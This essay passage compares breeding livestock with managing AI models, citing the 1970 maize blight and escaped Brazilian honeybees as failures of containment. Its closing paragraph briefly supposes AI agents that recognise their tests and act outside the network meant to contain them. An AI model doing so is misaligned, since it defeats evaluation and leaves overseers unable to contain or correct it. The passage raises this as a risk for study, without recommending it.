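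Breeding could work without a theory because most of the other conditions held. An animal usually resembles its parents, and a farmer can see a bad temper, keep the animal behind a fence and stop breeding from it. A dangerous bull injures a few people at most.

Breeders got into trouble when one of those conditions was missing. In 1970 a fungus destroyed about 15% of the American maize crop. Most of the plants shared an inherited trait that made them vulnerable, so a single failure was no longer small. African honeybees escaped from a breeding project in Brazil in 1957, mated with local bees and spread through much of the Americas. Their aggressive descendants have killed hundreds of people, and nobody has been able to recall them.

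*Machine pastoralism*, which compares running AI models to keeping livestock, raises the question of how smart an AI has to be before it is dangerous, which shepherds never had to ask about sheep. Domestication is good evidence that people can manage something adaptive by experience as long as they can contain it, see what it is doing and correct mistakes one animal at a time. It is much weaker evidence that they can manage an agent that may recognise its tests, runs in thousands of copies and can act outside the network its operators meant to keep it in.
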